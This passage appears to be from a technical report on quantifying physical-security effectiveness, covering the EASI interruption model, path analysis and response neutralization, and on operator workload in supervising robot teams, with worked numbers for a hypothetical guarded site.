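The published version lets the intruder's times vary as well as the guards'. It adds the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) of the response time and of all the intruder's remaining tasks. If the standard deviation of each of the intruder's tasks at the guarded site were 30% of its average time, the probability of interruption would fall from 0.61 to about 0.58. The standard deviation of the site's response time, 90 seconds, is also 30% of its mean. Gordon and Wyss (2005), in *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and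 Physical Security Effectiveness*, say that a later spreadsheet version of EASI fills in roughly this percentage automatically.

Bennett and Sasser also replaced Φ(x) with e^(1.7x) / (1 + e^(1.7x)), a close approximation that was easy to compute on a 1970s calculator. With that substitution, the result for the guarded site is still 0.61.

The last difference is which term includes the operator's judgment. Bennett and Sasser multiply detection by the probability of communication to the response force and have no separate term for assessing the alarm. The Sandia course counts assessment as part of detection. At the guarded site, assessment is part of c. The product is the same as long as the analyst includes assessment exactly once.

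Their worked example has the same weakness as the guarded site. A saboteur climbs a fence, crosses open ground under a television camera and gets through two alarmed doors. The camera has a 30% chance of detecting the saboteur, and each door alarm has a 97% chance. The guards need four minutes on average, but the first door alarm leaves them 3.6 minutes and the second leaves them six seconds. The probability of interruption is 0.35. Raising the camera's detection rate to 80% increases this to 0.75, while cutting the guards' average time to two minutes instead increases it to 0.91.

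The simple rule from the training course gives a less stable answer than EASI when times are close. At the guarded site, a response time of exactly 300 seconds means that the middle alarm comes just too late, so only the outer line counts and the answer is 0.45. At 299 seconds the middle line counts too, and the answer jumps to 0.85. The course partly avoids this by telling analysts to enter a response time that the guards can reliably meet rather than the average. A time that the team meets on nine nights out of ten would be about 415 seconds, which gives 0.45. This cautious figure is reasonable for a nuclear plant, but EASI's 0.61 is more useful for comparing possible improvements because EASI responds smoothly to small changes.

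### Uncertain inputs

An answer of 0.61 looks more precise than it is. If the owner's guess at the average response time could be off by a minute either way, the true figure might be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.75. Timing the team on a dozen nights would narrow that range more than any improvement to the formula.

Later versions show the range. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA, 2014) describes an extension by Terao and Suzuki that replaces EASI's fixed chances with probability distributions. They derive the probability of detection from how often a sensor's signal plus noise exceeds the alarm threshold. They use one distribution for human error in handling alarms and another for the arrival of the response. They ran 5,000 trials of an attack on a hypothetical facility and obtained a spread of interruption probabilities instead of a single number. The spread is only as reliable as the distributions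 the analyst chooses, but it shows a buyer that the true probability might be 0.5 when the single estimate is 0.61.

### Failures that happen together

The formula assumes that the lines fail independently. Under this assumption, an intruder who gets past the outer sensors is as likely as any other to set off the middle ones, and an operator who mishandles the first alarm still has a 90% chance of handling the second. Neither is very realistic, because heavy rain can blind two lines at once, and an operator who slept through one alarm may well sleep through the next.

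At the guarded site, this has only a small effect, because two-thirds of interruptions follow an alarm at the first line and so don't depend on later chances to detect the intruder. If the operator has a 90% chance of being alert for the whole intrusion and is otherwise asleep for all of it, the probability of interruption falls from 0.61 to 0.59. If instead the sensors' misses overlap as much as possible, so that anyone who evades a more sensitive line also evades the less sensitive ones, it falls to 0.57. With both problems, it is about 0.55.

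Those figures assume that the average detection rates are still right. A deliberate attack on the shared equipment makes that assumption false. If all three lines report over one computer network and an intruder disables it, the probability of interruption is 0.

Gordon and Wyss tested two ways of including such attacks in EASI, using a simple facility with a fence, a portal and a vault. One method adjusts each sensor's detection rate for the average effect of hacking. The other calculates a separate result for each plan, such as climbing in directly or hacking one network first, and takes the lowest as the site's score. They preferred the second because it identifies the plan an intruder would choose. They concluded that hacking first is attractive only if the network is weak and controls something whose loss would greatly help the intruder.

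Suppose the guarded site's network keeps out 70% of hackers. The site then scores 0.70 against an intruder who hacks first and 0.61 against one who only climbs the fence, so a sensible intruder climbs. If the network keeps out only 40%, the intruder hacks first and the site scores 0.40.

However, the method counts a failed hack as the end of the attack. An intruder whose hack fails can still climb the fence, unless the attempt alerted the guards. If the intruder can do that, the site with the stronger network would stop only 0.70 × 0.61, or about 43%, of attacks, and hacking first would be the better plan after all. Gordon and Wyss's conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether anyone notices failed hacks.

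Sandia National Laboratories and Idaho National Laboratory have since developed an exercise that combines a cyber attack on a hypothetical reactor's protection system with a physical attack on the reactor. One aim was to help designers plan the two kinds of security together. Sandia's *Cyber Physical Tabletop Exercise for Small Modular Reactor Facilities* (2026) describes the exercise.

### Many paths, and intruders who choose between them

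EASI scores one path at a time, but an intruder may take a different one. Suppose the outer sensors at the guarded site do not cover 5% of the fence. An intruder who climbs there faces only the middle and inner lines, so the probability of interruption is 0.37. Anyone who knows about the gap will use it, so the site's score should be 0.37, even if the rest of the fence scores 0.61.

For a small site, an analyst can run EASI on every path. Sandia National Laboratories' *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model*, the catalogue entry for an early personal-computer version, recommends a separate program for finding the weakest paths at complex sites. According to the training course, a typical facility has hundreds of paths, and the course teaches a program that searches them. The analyst draws the site as a series of nested areas and lists every door, wall and gate between them. The program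 then ranks the paths, and the lowest probability becomes the score for the whole site. If the intruder must also get out, as a thief must, the number of combinations is the square of the number of ways in.

Knowledge of the site also changes how an intruder moves. The course expects a well-informed intruder to avoid detection until the critical detection point and to minimise delay after it. The detection rates and times used in EASI should therefore come from tests with people who try to defeat the system, because results from people who just walk towards the fence will be too favourable.

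In *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design*, Ozkutuk and Chirayath simulated five kinds of intruder at a hypothetical nuclear research institute, ranging from one who picks a path at random to one who knows the layout and the critical detection point. They ran 100,000 simulations for each combination of intruder and insider help. The average probability of interruption was 0.86 for the random intruder and 0.83 for the best informed. When an insider also disabled some detection and delay along the path, the probability for the best-informed intruder fell to 0.73.

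At that institute, an insider helped an attacker more than a map did, but this may not be true of other sites. Knowing the paths helps little when they are all about equally hard, whereas at the guarded site, knowing about the gap behind the bins would reduce the figure from 0.61 to 0.37. Ozkutuk and Chirayath also found no linear relation between the cost of the detection equipment and the result. In their simulations, about $19,000 of equipment could give a probability of 0.98, while about $28,000 could give 0.6. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Physical Protection Systems in Small Modular Reactors* (Ozkutuk, 2025) applies the same approach to small reactors.

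All these intruders choose a plan before they start and stick to it. *Security Games with Layered Defenses* (Ling, Černý and colleagues, 2026) covers attackers who change routes along the way. In one of its examples, a first attempt on one route succeeds with probability 0.8, but if it fails, the defences tighten and a second attempt succeeds with probability 0.6. On another route, the probability of success is 0.7. The attacker's best strategy is to try the first route once and switch to the other if that fails.

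In their model, the defender decides how much time each layer should take the attacker to get through, within a fixed total. They prove that a defence designed for an attacker who always takes the most promising next step can do arbitrarily badly against one who plans ahead. They also show how to find the best attack efficiently. The attacker gives each route a score, its Gittins index, which depends only on that route's own layers and current state, and always works on the route with the highest score.

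"Arbitrarily badly" describes a mathematical worst case, and real sites may be far from it. The model also suits computer networks better than physical barriers, because its attackers can fail at one layer and try elsewhere, whereas someone who fails to climb a wall at the guarded site may soon face a response team. Still, the model shows that finding the weakest fixed path is not always enough.

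### What happens after the interruption

A response force interrupts an intruder if it arrives in time, even if it then loses. Bennett and Sasser assume that the force is at least strong enough to delay the intruder until more help arrives. That assumption is probably safe at the guarded site, where two guards face one person with hand tools, but less so against an armed group.

The Sandia course therefore adds a probability of *neutralization*, the chance that the guards gain control once they have interrupted the intruders. It defines a site's effectiveness as the product of the two probabilities. If the two guards at the guarded site stopped 95% of the intruders they reached in time, the site would stop 0.61 × 0.95, or 58%. However, the course's slides describe the common shortcut of multiplying probabilities from two separate simple models as "now-discredited". The course uses it only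 because a better analysis would take too long to teach. One likely problem is that the two probabilities are linked. Guards who arrive one at a time, out of breath and with seconds to spare, count as having interrupted the intruders but are in a poor position to stop them.

*Security-by-Design* (Evans and McCullough, 2025) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical small reactor. An earlier Sandia design relied on responders from outside the site, so it needed barriers that would delay attackers for at least 30 minutes. It also needed more responders, because attackers who had been inside for half an hour could take up strong positions before help arrived. The earlier design required the equivalent of 76 full-time security staff, compared with 48 for a new design with responders on site. A calculation of interruption alone would have missed this disadvantage, because it would count any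 response that arrived in time to interrupt the attackers as a success.

The number of attackers mattered too. Over two days, experts used simulation software to play through attacks on the new design. The first layout held against five attackers and failed against eight. After changes to the layout, the guards defeated eight without losing anyone. A handful of scenarios like these can reveal a weakness but is too few to estimate a success rate reliably.

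EASI also counts the site as beaten once the intruder completes the task, even if the harm comes later and someone could still prevent it. *Risk-informed Physical Security Assessment for Nuclear Power Plants* (Yadav, Christian and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis beyond that point. It links a simulation of an attack on a hypothetical nuclear plant to a simulation of the plant's staff, who start portable pumps and generators after attackers destroy the permanent ones. Across four severe attack scenarios, the combined probability of damage to the reactor core was 0.63 without the portable equipment and 0.26 with it.

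For a burglary at the guarded site, the equivalent would be to continue timing until the burglar is back over the fence. The inner alarm comes too late to keep the burglar out of the building, but it may come early enough to catch them before they leave the site.

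## Allowing for what the operator can handle

In the calculation for the guarded site, the operator took one minute per alarm and had a 90% success rate, however busy the night. Real operators get slower and miss more when alarms pile up. A useful model therefore includes the operator's limits, just as it includes a sensor's range.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can supervise effectively the *fan-out*. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from the usual formula:

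fan-out = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1

*Neglect time* is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the operator needs to restore that performance. If a robot can work alone for 4 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to eight others in the meantime, so the fan-out is 240/30 + 1 = 9.

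*Fan-out*, a 2004 conference paper by Olsen and Wood, uses a version that is easier to measure. It divides a robot's *activity time*, which is how long the robot keeps making progress after a command, by the interaction time. The two versions agree if the robot keeps working while the operator is interacting with it, as a car keeps moving while someone steers. A car needs steering almost constantly, so its activity time is barely longer than its interaction time and nobody can drive two at once. A factory robot that takes a day to set up and then runs for months has a very high fan-out.

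Olsen and Wood also describe a direct test: give an operator more and more robots until the team's results stop improving. Beyond that point the operator has no attention left, and extra robots may make the results worse. The test requires many trials because each team size needs its own set. Results can also level off because the task has no work for additional robots to do, as when three robots reach a single target no faster than one.

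Designers still use the simple ratio. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, used it to choose fleet sizes. In pilot trials, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Around half of the operator's interactions were take-offs, which took about 5 seconds each. The rest were manual control (38 seconds) and new route plans (51 seconds). These figures imply a fan-out of between 9 and 12.

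### Waiting and lost awareness

In the example with nine robots, each robot needs 30 seconds of attention in every 270, so the nine take up all of the operator's time. This works only if no two robots ever need help at once. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance suffered significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. That limit would allow six robots instead of nine.

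A robot that needs help may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell add both kinds of waiting to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In the example, the fan-out drops from 9 to 5 if each robot waits 30 seconds on average, and to 3 if each waits 90 seconds.

In an experiment, 12 people, most of whom had military training, each supervised four simulated drones on an attack mission. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 changes of plan and one with 13. A drone's wait averaged 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed a problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the session with 7 changes and 72% in the session with 13.

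Including the waits reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The 36% reduction was for the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But problems went unnoticed for four minutes on average, which is long enough to matter even if the figure is off by half.

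Neglect time also depends on the operator, not just the robot. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, separate the time a robot can run by itself from the time its operator thinks it can. They found that the two most common formulas overestimate fan-out, and that actual fan-out falls further below the robot's potential as the gap between these two times grows. Olsen and Wood had run into the same problem when they measured neglect time by letting simulated robots run until they got stuck. The results were far too high because real users stepped in early to steer robots away from dead ends. Users also gave the robots short errands that they trusted them to finish.

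Averages can also hide the moments when several machines need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots to handle objects such as test tubes and brushes, estimates from trials with one robot that a person looking after ten robots would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It notes that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

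### How extra sensors can weaken the guarded site

Alarms queue for the operator's attention, just as robots do. Suppose the guarded site has six sensors, two on each line, and foxes, wind and litter cause 10 false alarms an hour at each sensor. The operator needs 30 seconds on average to check an alarm, so the 60 false alarms an hour take up half of the operator's time.

If alarms arrive at random and one operator checks them in order, with checking times that vary in the way simple queueing models assume, the average time from alarm to decision is

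time per alarm = checking time / (1 − share of time busy)

With six sensors this is 30 / (1 − 0.5) = 60 seconds, the same time that the earlier calculation allowed. Suppose the owner thinks a probability of interruption of 0.61 is too low and adds sensors.

| Sensors | False alarms an hour | Operator busy | Mean time per alarm | Mean response | Probability of interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
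| 6 | 60 | 50% | 60 s | 300 s | 0.61 |
| 9, no better detection | 90 | 75% | 120 s | 360 s | 0.44 |
| 9, better detection | 90 | 75% | 120 s | 360 s | 0.49 |
| 12 | 120 | 100% | No limit | No limit | Falls as the backlog grows |

In the third row, the extra sensors raise the detection rates of the three lines from 50%, 80% and 90% to 60%, 85% and 95%. If the operator still took a minute per alarm, those rates would raise the probability of interruption from 0.61 to 0.67. The owner would expect that improvement but get a drop to 0.49, even though every sensor met its specification.

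Most of the model's simplifications make the site look better than it would be. Real false alarms come in bursts, because one gust can shake every sensor on a fence, and bursts make queues longer. The model also keeps the operator's success rate at 90%, which is optimistic for someone who is busy 75% of the time all night. On the other hand, the model assumes that the operator takes alarms strictly in order, whereas a good operator would look first at a series of alarms that moved towards the building. The table also keeps the standard deviation of the response time at 90 seconds, although it would rise with longer queues. Increasing it to match changes the results for nine sensors by only about 0.01. With 12 sensors, where the model gives an infinite wait, the real backlog would grow until the wind dropped or the operator started skipping alarms.

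Faster checking would help more than the extra sensors. If a better camera display cut the checking time to 20 seconds, the average time per alarm at the nine-sensor site would be 40 seconds and the probability of interruption would be about 0.72. Adding a second operator would have about the same effect.

The false alarms also make it impractical to bypass the operator and send every alarm straight to the response team. With six sensors, the team would get 60 false alarms an hour, each needing a four-minute run, or four hours of running per hour on shift. A twelve-hour night brings about 720 false alarms, so the operator must dismiss all but 0.3% of them to stay within the owner's limit of two wasted call-outs.

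### Sixteen search missions

In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) tested how much an operator adds to a real robot team. They adapted the Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which robots searched tunnels, underground urban spaces and caves for objects such as ropes, backpacks and mannequins representing survivors. A team scored a point for each object it correctly identified and located to within 5 metres. The experiment used the robots of CSIRO Data61, an Australian-led team that came second in the final on a tie-break.

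The robots' detectors gave many false alarms, and the contest limited how many reports a team could submit, so an operator checked every detection before submitting it. For the final, the team also programmed the robots to track detected objects on board so fewer candidate reports would reach the operator.

Four of the 16 missions were hour-long runs that the team had already recorded in Queensland caves. The robots and operators found 16 of 44 objects, including two that the operator spotted on the map. Operators drove robots by hand for only 3.6% of the time. This suggested that the robots might manage without direction, so the researchers ran 12 new half-hour missions at a test site in Brisbane.

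They built three courses with ramps, stairs, narrow gaps and dead ends, and hid 16 objects in each. Two expert operators, who had each done about 100 runs before, went through every course twice. The operator could direct the robots freely on the first run, while on the second the robots explored without direction. Most runs used three robots, and one pair of runs used four.

| Pair of runs | Objects found with an operator directing | Objects found without direction |
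|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first pair | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second pair | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first pair | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second pair | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first pair | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second pair | 16 | 16 |
| **Total out of 96** | **90** | **79** |

Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81, which seems to include two objects that the operator confirmed after the half-hour ended. Either way, most of the difference comes from the first pair on course 2. A new obstacle there left a narrow gap, and the undirected robots got stuck. The operator said afterwards that a couple of waypoints would probably have got a robot through. Without that pair, the totals are 76 and 72.

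An operator's direction therefore made little difference on most runs and a large difference on one. Its value is hard to measure with six pairs because one more course, with or without an awkward gap, could change the average considerably. Directed teams also covered about 11% more ground and found their first object after 2 minutes 24 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 2 seconds for undirected teams. Directed teams needed two emergency stops and undirected teams needed three, which is too few to compare.

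Operators did most of this with little direct control. They drove robots by hand for about two minutes per mission. For 70% of mission time, the robots ran in a mode where the operator set priorities, such as an area to explore first, and the robots worked out the rest.

But directing the robots delayed the checking of detections:

| Average time | Operator directing | Operator only checking |
|---|---|---|
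| From detection to the operator's first look | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| From first look to submitting the report | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

In one directed run, a robot detected the survivor mannequin after 43 seconds, but the operator didn't look at the detection until almost 11 minutes and submitted it after almost 14. In the matching undirected run, a robot found the same mannequin more than three minutes later, but the operator submitted it after less than eight minutes, six minutes sooner than in the directed run.

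Some of that delay may come from the experiment's design. The undirected run always came second, when the operator had already seen the course, and operators were not told to submit reports quickly. Operators also rated the directed runs as significantly more demanding, which fits with them having less attention to spare.

The undirected missions were not fully autonomous, despite the paper's title. A person still checked every detection, safety staff followed the robots with emergency stops, and the team had placed radio relays along the course in advance, a job that normally needs an operator. The experiment therefore shows what happens when an operator stops directing the robots but keeps judging their reports. It did not test the robots without an operator, but they would probably score much worse, given how many false alarms they produced.

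Robinson and colleagues suggest that operators either control fewer robots or hand over other tasks so that they can respond faster. At the guarded site, the operator could hand over the task of following the intruder on camera while new alarms come in.

### Supervising robot teams since 2025

In a more recent field test, one person appears to have run five robots. *MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of walking and wheeled robots searched a Swiss quarry for rocks and patches of coloured sand, as practice for prospecting on the Moon. It reports that the robots worked autonomously 86% of the time and completed 82.3% of their tasks, while the operator was busy 78.2% of the time.

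The final 40-minute run used only four robots, because water had damaged one earlier in the campaign. A second person worked at a separate science station. The 82.3% is the share of measurements the robots completed (14 of 17). The team as a whole identified 18 of the 32 targets, and Oberacker and colleagues blame the time limit for the targets it missed.

The figures also show how fan-out can mislead. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed measuring *robot attention demand*, the share of an operator's attention that one robot takes up. Oberacker and colleagues calculate it as

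attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

Attention demand is 1 divided by the fan-out. If the robots were autonomous 86% of the time, their attention demand was 14%, which gives a fan-out of about 7. Yet four robots kept the operator busy for 78.2% of the run, above the 70% at which performance tends to suffer.

The operator's time was split as follows:

- *Driving robots by hand:* 31.4%
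- *Monitoring:* 27.3%
- *Troubleshooting:* 19.5%

The attention demand calculation includes driving and troubleshooting but not monitoring. If all three grew in proportion to the number of robots, a fifth robot would bring the operator's attention demand close to 100%.

Much of the monitoring was needed because the damaged robot was the only one that could detect rocks automatically, so without it the operator had to mark possible targets by hand. Oberacker and colleagues rightly count it as a success that the team carried on after losing a robot, but the operator took over part of that robot's work. A team that relies on one operator to cover for broken robots has less redundancy than the number of robots suggests, especially if two break at once.

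For longer missions, Oberacker and colleagues want a lower workload and recommend having a second person do the driving. They aim for two or three operators to manage about ten robots, or three to five robots each.

Operators who share the work need to keep track of one another. Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, tested a display that several operators share while controlling several robots. They found that being together helped operators regulate their workload, and the shared display helped them stay aware of what the others were doing.

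Displays can also change how one person uses a team of robots. *HORUS* (2025) compared a mixed-reality interface for managing several robots with one that only allowed driving by hand. People using the mixed-reality interface tended to send robots to different areas, while those driving by hand often worked with one robot at a time. Average workload ratings were almost the same, at 2.43 and 2.48 out of 5. A better interface may therefore help an operator get more work from the robots without reducing the operator's workload.

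### Overreliance and late detection of failures

*Overreliance* means trusting a machine in situations where it is not good enough. It is closely related to losing *situation awareness*, the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. An operator who trusts a robot checks it less and so takes longer to notice when it fails.

In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, one version of the software predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes. In the busier session, operators with this version kept adjusting the schedule to remove predicted problems and overlooked current ones. Their drones waited significantly longer with unnoticed problems than those of operators with the most automated version. The recommendations were often reasonable individually, but fixing one conflict sometimes created another.

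The operators in the 16 missions, who were experts watching three or four robots, had trouble noticing faults too. One said of motor failures, "I don't really have a way of knowing", and found out only by checking the robot and seeing that it had not moved. Another realised only near the end of a run that the robots had missed a whole branch of the course. An operator also admitted submitting some reports late after being "distracted by robots doing cool things".

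The operators also trusted the robots too little at times. After watching the undirected runs, they said they had underestimated the robots and would intervene less in future. One recalled an earlier cave run in which operators who did not trust the robots took over, rolled them and damaged the hardware. More trust would have been right in that run but wrong at the narrow gap on course 2.

Higher trust is therefore a poor goal in itself. For example, suppose the owner of the guarded nine-sensor site buys software that labels each alarm "person" or "animal". It correctly labels 80% of false alarms "animal", but also mislabels 10% of real intruders that way. An operator who ignores every "animal" label will handle 81% of real alarms correctly instead of 90%, but will check only 18 false alarms an hour instead of 90. The average time per alarm will fall from 120 seconds to about 35. With the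 better detection rates, the probability of interruption rises from 0.49 to 0.68.

Ignoring the "animal" alarms is a sensible policy as long as the 10% figure holds. If an intruder discovers that the software labels anyone who crawls as an animal, he can crawl in, the operator will never look at the alarm, and the probability of interruption falls to 0. The owner could guard against this by having the operator check a random sample of "animal" alarms, and by paying someone to crawl across the site now and then to test the software.

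Researchers are also trying to measure and improve operators' awareness. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on teams of humanoid robots, describes a system that used eye tracking and task behaviour to classify an operator's awareness as high or low. It was correct 74% of the time in a simulated task with two robots. That accuracy might be enough for prompting a tired operator to look again, but it is too low for deciding when to take control away. The survey also reports that supervising more robots increases workload and can reduce awareness, and that more automation may encourage complacency.

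Another approach is to direct the operator's attention. The survey describes Fleet-DAgger, a method that sends the operator to robots that have failed, are uncertain or face higher risks. This should shorten the long waits that occur when problems go unnoticed, provided that the robots can detect these conditions. The method also assumes that a supervisor can switch between robots instantly, which leaves out the time needed to work out what a new robot is doing. Olsen and Wood list this as one of the four parts of interaction time, along with choosing a robot, solving its problem and giving it a command.

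Touch cues may also help. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) tested people who watched autonomous ground and air vehicles for hazards. Touch cues, with or without visual ones, improved awareness compared with visual cues alone and did not increase workload. But participants rated their own awareness, and people do not always know what they have missed. A stricter test would measure how quickly they noticed a hazard.

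### Finding failures at the handover

Many of these failures occur where a machine passes something to a person. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, offer a way to look for such failures before anyone builds the system. They build on work by LaMonica and colleagues that describes the human and the machine as two parallel loops, each with four stages (observe, orient, decide and act). The loops may run at very different speeds, and they exchange information at certain points.

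The method has five steps:

1. Draw the activities of the person and the machine in separate lanes.
2. Mark every arrow that crosses from one lane to the other.
3. Go through a general list of possible failures for each crossing.
4. Rewrite the relevant failures in terms of the actual system.
5. Trace each one back to its causes and forward to its effects.

For a machine that gives information to a person, the list includes six questions about the machine's output:

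- *Accuracy:* How often is the output acceptable?
- *Bias:* Is there a pattern to the unacceptable outputs?
- *Variability:* Does the same input always produce the same output?
- *Stability:* Does a small change in the input cause a large change in the output?
- *Uncertainty:* Does the machine take account of doubtful inputs and report how sure it is?
- *Robustness:* Does performance decline gradually near the limits of what the machine was designed for?

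Whether the person will use the output as the designer intended is a separate question. The person may rely on it too much (misuse) or ignore it (disuse).

Their example is an invented air traffic control system, inspired by a real incident in December 2023. An aircraft had declared a fuel emergency, and a controller with a complex, heavy workload missed an opportunity to land it earlier. In the invented system, an AI assistant recommends where to fit an unplanned arrival into the landing sequence. The controller also works out a sequence, then chooses between it and the assistant's recommendation.

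The important crossing is where the machine's decision becomes something for the controller to observe. Larwood and colleagues identify three ways it could fail: the recommended sequence may keep changing, the controller may not understand it, or the controller may take too long to understand it. They say the controller may not understand the sequence because the assistant is working with data near the limits of its design, or because small changes in the data keep altering the sequence.

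They then trace its consequences. A recommendation that the controller cannot understand in time is no help in that emergency. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may start ignoring the assistant even when it is right, or accepting its recommendations without understanding them. A test of the assistant alone could miss both outcomes, because each recommended sequence might be good. Possible remedies include a warning when the assistant nears its design limits, better training, and monitoring how often controllers accept its recommendations.

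The guarded site's labelling software has a similar crossing. As an intruder moves between standing and crawling, the label might flicker between "person" and "animal", and the operator might wait for it to settle. One remedy is to keep the "person" label on the screen for ten seconds after it appears. This would make the display more stable but give the operator a few more false alarms to check.

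The method finds possible failures but does not estimate how often they happen. Its worked example is a diagram of an imaginary system, so it provides no evidence that the method finds more failures than an experienced controller would. Larwood and colleagues mention time-dependency as a question to add to the list. It would be one of the first to ask at the guarded site, because the delay at the operator's screen depends on how many other alarms are already waiting.

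## Simulating the interactions and checking the interfaces

In the formula for the guarded site, an intruder takes seven minutes to reach the building, whatever the guards do. A real intruder who sees the guards' torches might run faster, hide or climb back over the fence. The team would then change direction, the operator would radio a new position, and the intruder would react again. Nobody can enter the time left in advance, because it depends on how the intruder, the team and the operator respond to one another.

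A formula can account for some interactions. For example, the queue of false alarms mainly lengthened the average response time, so the same sum still worked. Such a formula stops working when parts move in response to one another, change their behaviour with experience, or compete for something only one can use at a time, such as the response team when two alarms come at once. A simulation can handle these cases because it steps through time and calculates what each part does next from the situation at that moment.

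Barry, Koehler and Tivnan, in *Agent-Directed Simulation for Systems Engineering*, give a theoretical reason for simulating. They cite a proof by Buss and colleagues about collections of identical simple machines under one control rule. A computer can predict the machines' future efficiently if the rule ignores their states, but if the rule depends on those states, prediction belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient general method. Barry and colleagues conclude that no method is better than simulating such a system, which is a little too strong because the proof concerns the worst case and many real systems allow shortcuts.

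### What goes into an agent-based model

In an *agent-based model*, each part that moves or decides is a piece of software, called an agent, with its own rules. The modeller writes the rules for the agents and then watches what the whole does. The container-port model by Soyez and colleagues shows what the modeller has to specify:

- *States.* Each vehicle has a physical state, such as its position, and an internal state, such as its beliefs about the port.
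- *Rules.* These determine what a vehicle does, given its state and what it can perceive. For example, a vehicle that can no longer complete its mission reports this to the fleet it belongs to.
- *Environment.* This is the space the vehicles share. It has no beliefs, but it can change by itself and affect the vehicles, as when rain makes the quay slippery.
- *Schedule.* This sets when each agent acts. If vehicle 1 always moves first, it will always win the race for a free crane. The port model avoids this by collecting what all the agents are trying to do and then working out the combined result.

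The model also puts vehicles into groups, where each has one or more roles. A "transporter" carries containers and a "transmitter" passes on messages. A group's definition specifies how many members must fill each role and how much they must be able to do, for example one container an hour for a transporter and two messages a second for a transmitter. A requirement can apply to each member, to the group's total, or to both.

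Groups form four levels: single vehicles, coupled pairs, the fleet at each quay, and the whole port's fleet. Each level has its own schedule, so vehicles could move every second while the port's plan changes every hour.

When something breaks, each level passes up the problems it cannot solve. In one example, a quay has a single vehicle and a coupled pair that carries forty-foot containers. When one vehicle in the pair fails, the pair has no spare, so it reports the problem to the quay fleet, which swaps in the single vehicle. If the quay had no suitable vehicle, the problem would go up to the port fleet. If the port fleet could not solve it either, the modeller would learn that the goal could not be met.

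The swap restores the ability to carry long containers, but the quay loses the work the single vehicle was doing before. To find out how many fewer containers the quay handles in a day as a result, someone has to run the model many times and count.

### Repeated runs and a measured outcome

A single run of a model with random elements shows only one possible outcome, as does a single night at the guarded site. In *Agent-Based Modeling the Emergent Behavior of A System-of-Systems*, Hsu, Price and colleagues (2009) simulated between 2 and 20 agents wandering across a square field. Whenever two came close, one copied the other's speed and direction, until eventually all the agents moved as one group. The time this took rose and fell irregularly as the number of agents increased, and repeating the whole series gave different times.

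Hsu and colleagues took this as evidence that emergent behaviour is non-linear and hard to predict. But they seem to have plotted one run for each number of agents, so much of the irregularity could be chance. Averaging over a few hundred runs would show whether larger groups take longer.

Barry and colleagues repeated their runs in a model of a stadium entrance. Spectators walk down a corridor towards the turnstiles, and about one in 20,000 carries a bomb. Attackers avoid the guards and detonate their bombs if they see no way out. The guards combine readings from two infrared sensors and one millimetre-wave sensor, and stop a spectator when the evidence against them passes a threshold.

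The modellers varied this threshold and the position and angle of each sensor. They ran 2,000 combinations 30 times each. They scored each combination on two measures of effectiveness, the probability of detecting a bomb and the probability of a false alarm.

Mildly aggressive guards did best. More aggressive ones stopped too many innocent people, and passive ones missed too many threats. The paper's advice on sensor placement is less useful because it first recommends putting the infrared sensors behind the millimetre-wave sensor, then says the best arrangements had them in front.

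Results for the same arrangement varied widely from run to run. The best single run came from an arrangement whose average score was much lower, and Barry and colleagues treat that run as an anomaly. If they had run each arrangement only once, they might have recommended that arrangement.

### Robot teams that break down and lose contact

*Capability-aware Task Allocation and Team Formation Analysis for Cooperative Exploration* (Ginting, Otsu and colleagues, 2022) models Team CoSTAR's robots in the Subterranean Challenge, the underground search contest described in the previous section. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory led the team.

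The model divides the course into sectors, joined by passages that may contain hazards such as stairs. It is a *Markov decision process*, which means that a planner chooses actions, chance and those actions determine what happens next, and the planner aims for the highest expected reward. Here the reward is the number of objects that the robots find and report. Three rules make the robots' choices depend on one another and on the base station:

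- A robot that fails to get past a hazard stays broken for the rest of the mission.
- A find outside radio range earns nothing until the robot returns to report it. If the robot breaks down on the way back, the team loses the find.
- The operator can guide only one robot at a time, while the others act by themselves.

The first test took place in a small building with two floors joined by a staircase, where a team could expect to find at most four objects.

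| Team | Average objects reported | Average robots lost |
|---|---|---|
| One wheeled robot | 2.07 | 0.86 |
| One legged robot | 2.57 | 0.59 |
| Two wheeled robots | 2.56 | 1.53 |
| One of each | 3.58 | 0.59 |
| Two legged robots | 3.61 | 0.60 |

Adding a second wheeled robot to the first increases the number of objects found by only half an object, because the stairs are likely to stop both robots. Adding a robot of either kind to a legged robot increases the number by about one. The mixed team is therefore a good choice if wheeled robots are cheaper, but the model does not show that it finds more objects than a team of two legged robots.

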